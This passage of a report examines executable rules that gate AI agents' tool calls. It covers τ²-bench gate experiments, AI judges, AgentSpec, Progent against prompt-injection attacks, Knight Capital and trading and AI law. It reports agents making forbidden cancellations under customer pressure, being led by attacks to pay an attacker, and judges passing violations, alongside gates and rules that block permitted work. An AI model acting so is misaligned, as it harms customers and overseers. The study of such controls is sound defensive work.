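where $B$ means a business-class ticket, $H$ a booking made within the last 24 hours, $X$ a flight the airline has cancelled, $I$ travel insurance, and $R$ a reason that the insurance covers, such as illness. The main fault was to make $R$ a condition of every cancellation:

$$R \land (B \lor H \lor X \lor I).$$

A business-class customer without a covered reason can cancel under the first formula but not the second. Other failures came from requiring the customer's latest message to confirm the cancellation.

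The faulty rules had passed all the checks. The recorded runs contained only three decisions about cancellations, and the judge had marked all three as violations, so a rule forbidding every cancellation would have matched all three verdicts. The same underlying model did both the translating and the judging, so the checks would have missed any misreading common to both. Three tasks are a small test of a policy with several dozen rules, so the overall error rate could be higher or lower.

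Text that already resembles a program is easier to translate into rules. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026), a model converts a procurement plan into a list of steps with their prerequisites. A gate then refuses steps that are blocked, finished or cancelled. To isolate the quality of the rules, the researchers paired the gate with a simple program that attempts whatever the user asks for. This combination scored 1.00 with the correct rules and 0.99 with the model's version. But the plan named each step and stated that the agent should perform it only once, which leaves far less to interpret than an airline's cancellation policy.

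The faulty airline rules, like VIGIL's calendar rule without the word "bulk", caused false blocks. If a translator drops a prohibition, it causes a miss, which is harder to notice.

### Does code remove interpretation?

Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher who studies computational law, argues that natural language keeps law open to challenge. Someone who disagrees with a decision can propose another reading of the text, and a court has to answer it. Code fixes one reading in advance and applies it to cases nobody had considered. Laurence Diver, a legal scholar, adds that code takes effect at once. With a written rule, people have time before it is enforced to question it or decline to apply it where the result would be absurd.

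Advocates of "rules as code" want governments to publish an official coded version of suitable laws, ideally drafted alongside the text. They argue that programmers ask what happens in every case, so they find gaps and contradictions while lawmakers can still fix them. According to an OECD report summarized in *The Legislative Recipe* (2021), if machines can apply rules consistently, there is also less need for individual interpretation, and the implementation comes closer to the law's original intent.

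The copyright experiment counts against the OECD's claim about interpretation. Three trained people working separately wrote almost no rules with the same meaning, so coding a law requires interpretation. The coder's reading then applies to everyone, which supports Hildebrandt's concern. But this happens whenever an agency automates a law, whether or not it publishes the code. Robodebt's averaging rule was a private reading of the Act, and an official public version might have been easier to challenge.

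Robodebt better supports the critics' concern that automated decisions are hard to challenge. Debt notices didn't explain the calculation, and the department deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, far more than lawyers and tribunals could examine one by one. Officials, rather than the software, were responsible for some of these problems, because they chose what to put in the letters and how to respond to the tribunal.

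The advocates' best evidence is the French benefits bug and the agreement gained in the two-hour meeting, which both suggest that careful joint coding finds mistakes. However, the bug was in an existing program rather than in the law, so it doesn't show that coding improves legislation. Researchers could test this better by giving the same draft law to two teams, only one of which also writes code, and counting the gaps each team finds before enactment.

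Both sides could accept code for some laws and not others. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who hold that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code and that provisions requiring judgment need a human decision-maker. *The Legislative Recipe* notes that the available code concentrates on law that "can be expressed as an arithmetic operation". Limiting code to such laws is sensible but not sufficient. Robodebt's calculation was simple arithmetic, but it produced false debts because the system lacked data on what people had earned in each fortnight.

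*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes pairing coded clauses with the provisions they implement and giving the code only as much authority as the legislation grants it. Other law, including court decisions, would still apply. A person could then argue that the code misstates the law, which would be much harder if the code were the law.

### Test cases, joint drafting and exceptions

Lawyers can check a program without reading its code if they write down example cases and the correct result for each. This addresses a problem that Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos encountered when they modeled European data protection law in logic. Legal experts need to validate the formulas but are unlikely to understand the notation. The worker with 13 paid fortnights and 13 unpaid ones would be a good test case for a benefits program. The correct debt is zero, so a result of A$1,300 would reveal the error before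 anyone receives a letter.

Tests for the airline example should include one permitted cancellation for each of the four routes to cancellation, with the other three closed, and at least one forbidden cancellation, such as an insured customer with an uncovered reason. A business-class customer with no covered reason would have exposed the main fault in the translation. But tests cover only the cases somebody thinks of, and few people drafting a rule about vehicles would think of a vehicle used as a war memorial.

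The copyright experiment suggests that joint drafting helps most with the choice of terms. A record of why the drafters chose each rule is also useful. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability by design* that the process of turning a passage into rules implicitly contains an explanation of those rules. For the payment program, the record could state that "recently changed" became 72 hours because suppliers usually notice a false change within three days. If that changed, staff would know to reconsider the 72-hour figure.

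Some terms are better left open. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose that a system list what remains unsettled about a request's meaning, evidence, procedure and authority. In their travel-booking example, a missing meeting time is marked "ask" so that the agent doesn't guess. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiment. In the payment program, "goods in good order" could likewise stay open until someone in the warehouse confirms it.

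People also need a way to object when a rule gives a clear but wrong answer, because the gate won't escalate such a case. If correcting a typing error delays a supplier's payment, the supplier should be able to reach someone who can release it. That person should first call the supplier on a number already on file, since a fraudster would also ask for an exception. If staff keep granting the same exception, the company should change the rule. Robodebt's department instead corrected the cases that people won on appeal and left the averaging rule in place.

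The Royal Commission also recommended a body to monitor automated decisions by government agencies, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. This body would need access to legal advice and worked cases as well as the business rules. When the Ombudsman began investigating Robodebt, officials supplied a 2017 legal opinion that supported averaging, but they withheld the 2014 advice against averaging until the Ombudsman pressed for that advice.

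## Do explicit rules improve what AI agents do?

A gate changes the outcome only when an agent proposes an action its policy forbids. Many researchers measure how often that happens with τ²-bench, a benchmark Victor Barres and colleagues published in 2025. In it, an AI agent works in customer service for an airline, a shop or a phone company, while a second language model plays the customer. The agent has the company's policy in ordinary English, tools for looking up records and tools for changing them. As *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains, some tasks require the agent to change a record and others require it to refuse a request. The agent succeeds only if it leaves the database in the right state and tells the customer the right things.

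The airline's tools don't enforce the airline's policy. The cancellation tool checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the policy forbids it. The agent gets no error and may tell the customer that everything is settled. The shop's cancellation tool is stricter and returns an error unless the order is still pending.

### Four gates for the airline

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, put four gates in front of the airline's tools. Each is a short piece of ordinary code that checks the proposed call against the current database and gives the agent a reason when it refuses. The gates enforce these rules:

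- Cancel a reservation only if its fare, booking time, insurance and flown flights make it eligible.
- Don't remove bags or charge the wrong price for them.
- Don't change the number of passengers.
- Don't change a record that the agent hasn't read in this session.

The researchers ran each of the 50 airline tasks five times with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They then repeated the test with 15 new runs per task and tried the same gates on the newer GPT-5.2.

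| Agent | Runs per task | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, replication | 15 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The GPT-5.2 result is much less certain. Nobody has replicated it, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. But even this stronger model proposed calls that the gates blocked, in 43 of 250 runs.

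The gates also made GPT-4o mini more consistent. It completed 8% of tasks in all five runs without them and 26% with them. Most of the gain came from tasks in which a gate blocked something, which Reddy and colleagues express as

$$\Delta \approx p_{\text{fire}} \times \Delta_{\text{fire}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{fire}}$ is the share of tasks in which a gate blocks at least one call, and $\Delta_{\text{fire}}$ is the gain on those tasks. A gate blocked at least one call in 26 of the 50 tasks. Success on those 26 rose by 19.2 points, which accounts for about 10 points of the 12.4-point overall gain. Success on the other 24 rose by 5 points, which could be chance.

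In one task, the customer lies about a time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without gates did so in at most one of 16. The gate has an advantage because it reads the time from the database. In another task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and never found a permitted solution.

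The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers tested the gates on the same 50 tasks they used to write them. The replication used new runs but no new tasks. The gain also depends heavily on which tasks are chosen, and on eight tasks picked for their many violations it was 30 points instead of 12.4. FORGE's rise from 58% to 98% on this benchmark was also measured on a selection of six tasks.

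It is also unclear whether the block or the explanation helped the agent. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately, using a gate of 45 rules written in Lean. It ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks from all three companies. The success rate was 72.7% without a gate, 68.9% with a gate that only refused, and 70.9% with one that also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The difference between the two gated results could be due to chance. But agents that received an explanation later completed 9.1% of the refused actions properly, compared with 5.5% for those that received only a refusal. Explanations therefore seem worth giving, though neither gate raised overall success in this experiment.

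### Correct blocks and false blocks

Gate precision is the share of a gate's blocks that are correct. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoids the blocked change. They checked five candidate gates, including one for basic-economy tickets that they left out of the final four.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% |
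| Record not yet read | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate blocked actions 42 times, and 40 of those blocks were wrong. The cancellation gate produced most of the gain, and it was the only one of the five gates whose removal lowered success. Removing any of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points, although some of these differences may be chance. Precision also doesn't count missed violations, so a gate that catches one obvious violation and allows a hundred others still scores 100%.

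The shop served as a control. Across eight tasks, agents succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 of 64 with them. The shop's tools already rejected most forbidden calls, so the gates could stop few others, and a bug in one gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. A company that controls its own tools may do better to put the rule inside the tool.

An audit can also miss an error in the gate's rules when the audit's own rules contain the same error. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model turn the airline's policy into rules and compared them with a handwritten set. In a replay of recorded runs, the handwritten rules agreed with all 228 refusals. A separate review found that some of these refusals stopped customers with basic-economy tickets from upgrading their cabin, which the policy allows but both sets of rules misread it as forbidding.

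### An experiment in which gates didn't help

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on each of 90 airline and shop tasks three times under each of four conditions, for 2,160 runs in total. Without gates, the agent made a change in a task that called for none in 11.1% of runs (19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the shop).

In the other three conditions, a second language model reviewed each proposed change. In the mildest, the system recorded the reviewer's objection and made the change anyway. In the next, the agent could revise its proposal twice, after which the last version took effect. Only the strictest condition could block a change. Im compared this condition with having no gates and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes for either model at either company.

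The reviewer received only a digest containing the first 800 characters of each of the last 20 messages. If the digest exceeded 6,000 characters, it was reduced to the last eight messages. In one shop run, the customer wanted to modify an order, which the policy allows while the order is pending. The order's status appeared at character 950 of a lookup result, so the digest cut it off. The reviewer rejected the change five times, mostly for lack of confirmation that the order was pending, and the run ended without the change. In another run, the digest omitted the messages in which the customer proved their identity.

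This probably hurt the shop more, because 59.4% of its lookup results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 27.5% of the airline's. In 17 pairs of shop runs with GPT-4.1, the agent decided correctly whether to change anything only in the run without gates, and in 4 pairs it did so only in the run with them. That difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Im traced the fault in two runs and didn't repeat the experiment with a better digest, so the fault remains a suspected cause of the overall result.

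### What AI judges missed

Companies often have a language model read a conversation and judge whether the agent did well. To test such judges, Im and a colleague labeled 120 of the runs by hand. They confirmed 11 forbidden changes and found 55 fully correct runs. The table compares how several judges rated these runs after reading the full conversation with how a simple rule-based check performed.

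| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule-based check | 0 | 2 |

The GPT-4.1 judges passed nearly every run, perhaps because a conversation can end politely, with the customer satisfied, even when the agent has made a forbidden cancellation. GPT-5.6 Sol did better, but when given the policy, it also failed most of the correct runs. Less strict judges can also object to permitted actions. Sankar and colleagues checked 88 runs that their AI judge had flagged and found 18 cases in which the agent had turned on roaming for a customer whose line was abroad, which the rules allowed.

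The rule-based check compares whether the task required a change with whether the agent made one. The first comes from the benchmark's answer key, which a deployed system doesn't have. Im suggests that a company could specify in advance which types of request require a change. That wouldn't work for cancellations, because whether to cancel depends on the ticket. The company would need the full cancellation rule, and could then use it to check each cancellation before allowing it.

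The check was also certain to catch all 11 forbidden changes. Im counted a change as forbidden only if the annotators judged the decision wrong and the answer key called for no change, and the check flags every change of that kind. A fairer comparison covers all 53 runs in which the annotators found the decision about a change wrong. The check caught 24 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy, caught 34. In most of the runs the check missed, the agent was right to make a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

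### Why the two studies disagree

Reddy and colleagues and Im used the same benchmark, but they tested very different gates.

| | Reddy and colleagues | Im |
|---|---|---|
| What the gate read | The proposed call and the database | A shortened record of the conversation |
| Who decided | Fixed code | GPT-4.1 mini |
| Main measure | Whether the agent completed the task | Whether the agent made a change when none was due |
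| Agents | GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2 | GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 |

Im's result is weak evidence against executable rules, because a language model made the decisions and often lacked the facts. It is better evidence that adding an AI reviewer can fail. Ray's stricter judge similarly stopped attacks mainly by blocking most calls. Im's experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit. In 11 paired runs of GPT-4.1 mini on airline tasks, a forbidden change occurred only without gates, and in 4 it occurred only with them.

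Other studies of code-based gates have counted forbidden changes directly. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, agents without a gate carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbade, and agents with one carried out none. A working gate should produce zero violations in such a test, because the researchers counted them with the gate's own rules. Yu and colleagues used a harder test, counting violations with the separate handwritten set. With Google's Gemma 4 26B, the share of changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. About half of the shop's remaining violations involved two rules that the language model had never extracted from the policy.

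The starting rate of 66.3% depends heavily on what counts as a violation. The airline gate mostly blocked changes that the customer hadn't confirmed. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the rate falls to 36.8%. Im's 19.3% is lower partly because it leaves out every unconfirmed change in tasks that called for a change.

Task success can also hide violations. At the shop, Yu and colleagues' agent completed 52.4% of runs without the gate and 50.2% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But 52 of the 239 successful runs without the gate broke a rule on the way, compared with 11 of 229 with it. Under the looser reading of "yes", most of those 52 runs were compliant, so the gate's advantage almost disappears.

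Even rules written as fixed code need checking before use. A language model's first version of one rule blocked every tool until the customer had proved their identity, so it also blocked the tools for proving it. In an experiment without automatic checks for such faults, 8 of 14 airline rules couldn't work at all.

### Showing, warning and blocking

Zhang and colleagues used the same 50 airline tasks to compare ways of giving an agent the rules. A language model turned the policy into 16 rules. The agent, Qwen3-235B, also had the written policy in every version.

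| How the agent meets the coded rules | Success | Forbidden changes made in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 39% | 26 |
| It sees what the rules imply for each record | 52% | 4 |
| The gate refuses once, then allows an identical call | 49% | 8 |
| The gate always refuses | 54% | 0 |

The success rates of the three versions with coded rules are too close to rank. Showing the agent what the rules imply may therefore account for most of the improvement in ordinary service, while only a firm refusal stops the last violations. When the gate allowed a second attempt, the agent often gave in to pressure from the customer. In one case, the customer said a colleague had promised the cancellation, and the agent went ahead as a goodwill gesture.

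The same gate made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-35B, whose success rate went from 73.0% to 75.5%. Without the gate, this agent broke a coded rule in only 7 of 200 runs, so preventing those violations could add at most 3.5 points. It also made mistakes that an eligibility rule can't detect, such as booking the wrong flight or entering the wrong passenger details in a change that the policy allowed.

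A company can estimate the possible benefit with little effort by running its rules over recordings of its agent. If the rules would have blocked something in 3% of runs, a gate may still be worthwhile to prevent rare but serious losses, but it won't noticeably raise the success rate. Model size is a poor guide to how often an agent breaks rules. Qwen3.5-9B broke a rule in only 3% of runs, while the much larger Qwen3-235B did so in 24%. Zhang and colleagues adjusted two rules after comparing them with the benchmark's reference solutions, so their gate also benefited somewhat from the test tasks.

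### AgentSpec

Customer service is only one use for such rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. The payment program's approval rule would look like this:

```
rule @approve_large_payment
trigger Pay
check above_5000
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent is about to pay, AgentSpec runs the check `above_5000`, which a programmer has to supply. If the check returns true, a person has to approve the payment. AgentSpec can also respond by stopping the agent, carrying out a different action or prompting a language model to reconsider.

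Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on three kinds of agent. The rules intercepted over 90% of the unsafe programs that a coding agent tried to run and prevented traffic violations in all eight driving scenarios. A simulated household robot stopped carrying out dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, in every category, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers based the coding rules on descriptions of the risks in the test set, so the coding results also show how well rules work against dangers that the rule writers already know about.

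OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, wrote rules that caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One of its rules for a robot banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

AgentSpec rules name specific tools, and *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that rules written for one set of tools caught almost nothing when applied to another. The rules work best when a single action is enough to reveal a violation, which helps explain why AgentSpec did poorly in Li and colleagues' main test of VIGIL. However, AgentSpec caught 96.7% of violations in AgentDojo recordings.

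### Progent

Writing rules for every request a general assistant might receive would take too long. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a new set of rules for each request. If the user asks for a summary of their email, the rules allow reading email but not sending it. The model can propose changes as it learns more, and a solver checks whether each change would allow anything new. If it would, the change needs approval; otherwise, it takes effect at once.

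Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo. They used GPT-4o to run the agent and write the rules, and approved every new permission automatically. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 79.4% to 76.3%, a much smaller loss than FORGE's on the same benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 4, the share of successful attacks fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

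Independent tests of Progent have found larger drops in task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), 3.8% of attacks succeeded against Progent, and the agent completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with Gemma 4 26B, the attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 62.5%.

Most of the attacks that still succeeded in the banking test occurred when the user asked the agent to pay a bill without giving the account number. Rules based on that request can't identify the right account, so they allowed a payment to the attacker. Yu and colleagues' own gate instead used a fixed rule from the written policy, which allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in earlier transactions. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked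 payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself. Overall, the agent completed 70.8% of ordinary tasks with this gate.

Handwritten rules can also make Progent stricter. *Bounded Agents* (2026) ran AgentDojo tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 and found that no attack succeeded against Progent when its rules were written by hand.

The agents in all these tests are no longer the strongest available, and a gate may help less with newer ones. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a small test of two 2026 models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 attacks in each condition. Without a defense, neither model fell for any attack. A strict list of approved payees therefore prevented no successful attacks, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% because it blocked a genuine first payment to a new payee. The list might have helped against a stronger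 attack. Asking a person to approve first payments would probably keep that protection and still let the genuine payment through.

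## Where does the law already require such limits?

Since 2011, American stockbrokers that can send orders to an exchange have had to check each order against preset limits before sending it, and reject any that would exceed them. The company that runs the payment program, by contrast, can decide for itself whether a gate is worth the ordinary tasks it blocks.

### The Market Access Rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted this requirement as Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. The rule also covers brokers that let customers trade directly on an exchange through the broker's access (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, 2010).

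The Code of Federal Regulations (*§ 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires a broker to have two kinds of financial check. The first rejects orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The second rejects orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they seem to be duplicates, and it must examine orders both individually and over short periods.

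The threshold check works much like the payment program's daily limit, but with two totals. Let $E_k$ be customer $k$'s exposure, counting orders that are still waiting to trade, $L_k$ that customer's limit, and $L$ the limit for the whole firm. In simplified form, a new order worth $v$ from customer $k$ may go to the exchange only if

$$E_k + v \le L_k \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j E_j + v \le L.$$

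Suppose a broker has a limit of $40 million for each of its three customers and $100 million for the whole firm. The customers' exposures are $35 million, $35 million and $28 million. If the third customer sends an order for $3 million, it would bring that customer's exposure to only $31 million but the firm's to $101 million, so the broker has to reject the order.

The SEC lets brokers set their own numerical limits, but thresholds must be "appropriate" and controls "reasonably designed". A small broker and a large bank can therefore use different limits. A broker could also choose a limit too high to stop anything, and the SEC would then have to show that the choice was unreasonable.

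The financial checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's own risk software can't replace them. A broker may delegate some of the regulatory checks, such as whether a person is barred from trading a security, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final client better, but the original broker remains responsible for them. The control requirement is close to Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the monitor, because it prevents customers with a motive to loosen the financial checks from doing so.

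The broker reviews the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive certifies that they comply. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for that certificate. No regulator has to approve the controls in advance.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, took "parent" orders from the rest of Knight's system and sent them to exchanges as smaller "child" orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes how the router failed:

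1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest Power Peg.
2. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg.
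3. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check, and nobody noticed.
4. On 1 August the eighth server received orders with the flag and started Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled.

In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and was short about $3.15 billion of other stocks. It lost over $460 million.

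Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw the positions growing and couldn't tell where they came from. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

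Knight had several controls that might have stopped the orders.

| Control | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on customer orders | They ran before the orders reached SMARS, where the fault was |
| Cap on prices 9.5% away from the market | It didn't cover these 212 orders, which had arrived before the opening |
| PMON, a screen showing positions | It showed trades only after execution, gave no alerts, didn't display the limits and ran late that morning |
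| $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected | It had no link to any program that could block an order |

Comparing the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it would have worked best. The SEC names this as one of the missing controls. It could have blocked the first child order that exceeded its parent, before Knight had built up an unwanted position. Another part of Knight's system already had the necessary information, since it recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it didn't send this to SMARS.

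The $2 million limit would have worked almost as well if Knight had connected it to the router. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in about 2,700 seconds, an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, they would have passed the limit within the first second, and even with a one-minute delay, the limit would have stopped SMARS at about $150 million, or 2% of the final total. These estimates are rough because the positions probably grew unevenly and the account held other positions too.

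A limit on the size of each order would probably have done nothing, because the average execution was about 100 shares, an ordinary size. The router caused the damage through many small trades, much like a program that makes ten payments of €5,000, so only a running total could have caught it.

Knight was already subject to the Market Access Rule, so it is hard to cite the case as evidence that legal duties work. When the compliance department assessed the firm's controls in 2011, it mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. That October, a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from leftover test data, and Knight fixed only the system involved. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that it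 should have stated that the controls did comply.

The law required a firm-wide limit that could block orders, and Knight's own reviews never found that it was missing. An outside test using a simulated order above the limit would have shown this in minutes. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule, after losing nearly 40 times that amount in the trading itself.

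### The EU's list of controls

EU law is more specific about what the gate must contain. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of their orders, and the number of messages they send to an exchange. As in the US, firms decide how high to set each limit.

Two further requirements closely fit the Knight case. A firm must count an order toward its limits as soon as it sends the order, so exposure can't build up unseen while orders wait to trade. It must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat. Once a strategy reaches that number, the system switches off until a designated staff member turns it back on, which would have stopped Knight's router from continuing without a person's permission.

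The regulation also requires a kill function, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. The text of the US rule doesn't mention one. The kill function is a backup for the limits, because it can't reverse a completed trade and somebody has to decide to use it. The European Commission allows a monitoring system up to five seconds to raise an alert. At Knight's average rate, about 7,400 executions and $12 million of unwanted positions would accumulate in that time, before anybody had read the alert.

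A firm may override its controls to send a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must first verify the case, and a designated person must authorize it. This resembles the payment program's escalation, except that two parts of the firm have to agree.

ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explains how strict a block should be in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A "soft block" warns a trader, who may override it. A "hard block" is a limit that traders can't get around by changing its settings or splitting a large order into smaller ones. ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory and soft blocks strongly recommended. To catch loops, it also expects firms to check the combined size of child orders against their parent order, a check that Knight lacked.

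The briefing isn't binding, but it draws on a review that national regulators carried out in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. The review found that most firms had built the required controls into their trading, but practice varied and the controls were "not always robust". Fourteen years after Knight, regulators were still explaining that limits on individual child orders are not enough.

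Firms assess their own compliance each year. Internal auditors, if the firm has them, review the assessment, and senior management approves it. Unlike the US rule, the EU regulation prescribes a numerical test. Each year firms must test their systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. National regulators supervise the results.

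Exchanges provide a second check on a firm's orders. The EU rules for trading venues, as reproduced by Better Regulation, require them to limit the number of orders each member sends per second, run their own pre-trade controls, and be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders. An exchange's controls don't share the firm's software faults, although the exchange can't see all of the firm's positions elsewhere.

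### What broader laws ask for

Outside trading, lawmakers have mostly given people the power to intervene, without stating what a program must refuse to do.

| Instrument | Limit that a program enforces | Human power to intervene | How compliance is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not expressly required | Required for high-risk systems | Assessment by the provider or an outside body, then market surveillance |
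| GDPR, Article 22 | None | Required for some decisions | Complaints, data protection authorities, courts |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Time and area, without fixed numbers | "Appropriate" human judgment | Testing and senior review inside the department |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Recommended | Recommended | No compliance check, because it is voluntary |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, according to the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The version quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that they must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a button or something similar.

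The article doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to react, or which actions must wait for one. Being able to reverse an output also helps little once a transfer has reached a fraudster. The Act's closest equivalent to the payment program's `needs-approval` rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A gate could require two confirmations, but it couldn't ensure that the people giving them were competent.

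A recital of the Act goes further and mentions "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), which is a fair description of a gate. But recitals, the introductory passages of EU laws, guide interpretation and don't create duties on their own, and this one applies only "where appropriate".

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that postponed it came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case (*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Some systems already on the market by then get a grace period. The wording of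 Article 14 hasn't changed. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready.

Those standards would define what counts as adequate oversight. Providers of most stand-alone systems will assess their own compliance and keep technical documentation for the authorities. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but no document from the provider can establish whether people use such powers well.

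Article 14's human-oversight duty applies to neither of the main examples so far. Paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and ESMA notes that AI-based trading is currently excluded too, although the EU reviews the list every year. An AI trading system must still meet the strict numerical limits in the older trading rules.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

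A broker must let a program refuse an order without asking anyone, but a bank whose program refuses a person's loan in the same way may be making the kind of decision that Article 22 of the GDPR restricts, however clear and accurate the rule is. The difference makes sense because a rejected borrower may lose a house, while a rejected trader can usually correct the order and send it again.

Article 22 doesn't specify how much a person has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited one way of avoiding the rule. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant credit. People can complain to a data protection authority, which can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover,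 whichever is higher. A separate proposal to change EU data protection law was still before the European Parliament in May 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, comes closer to an executable limit. It requires a weapon system to complete an engagement within a time and geographic area that match what its commander and operator intend. If the system can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

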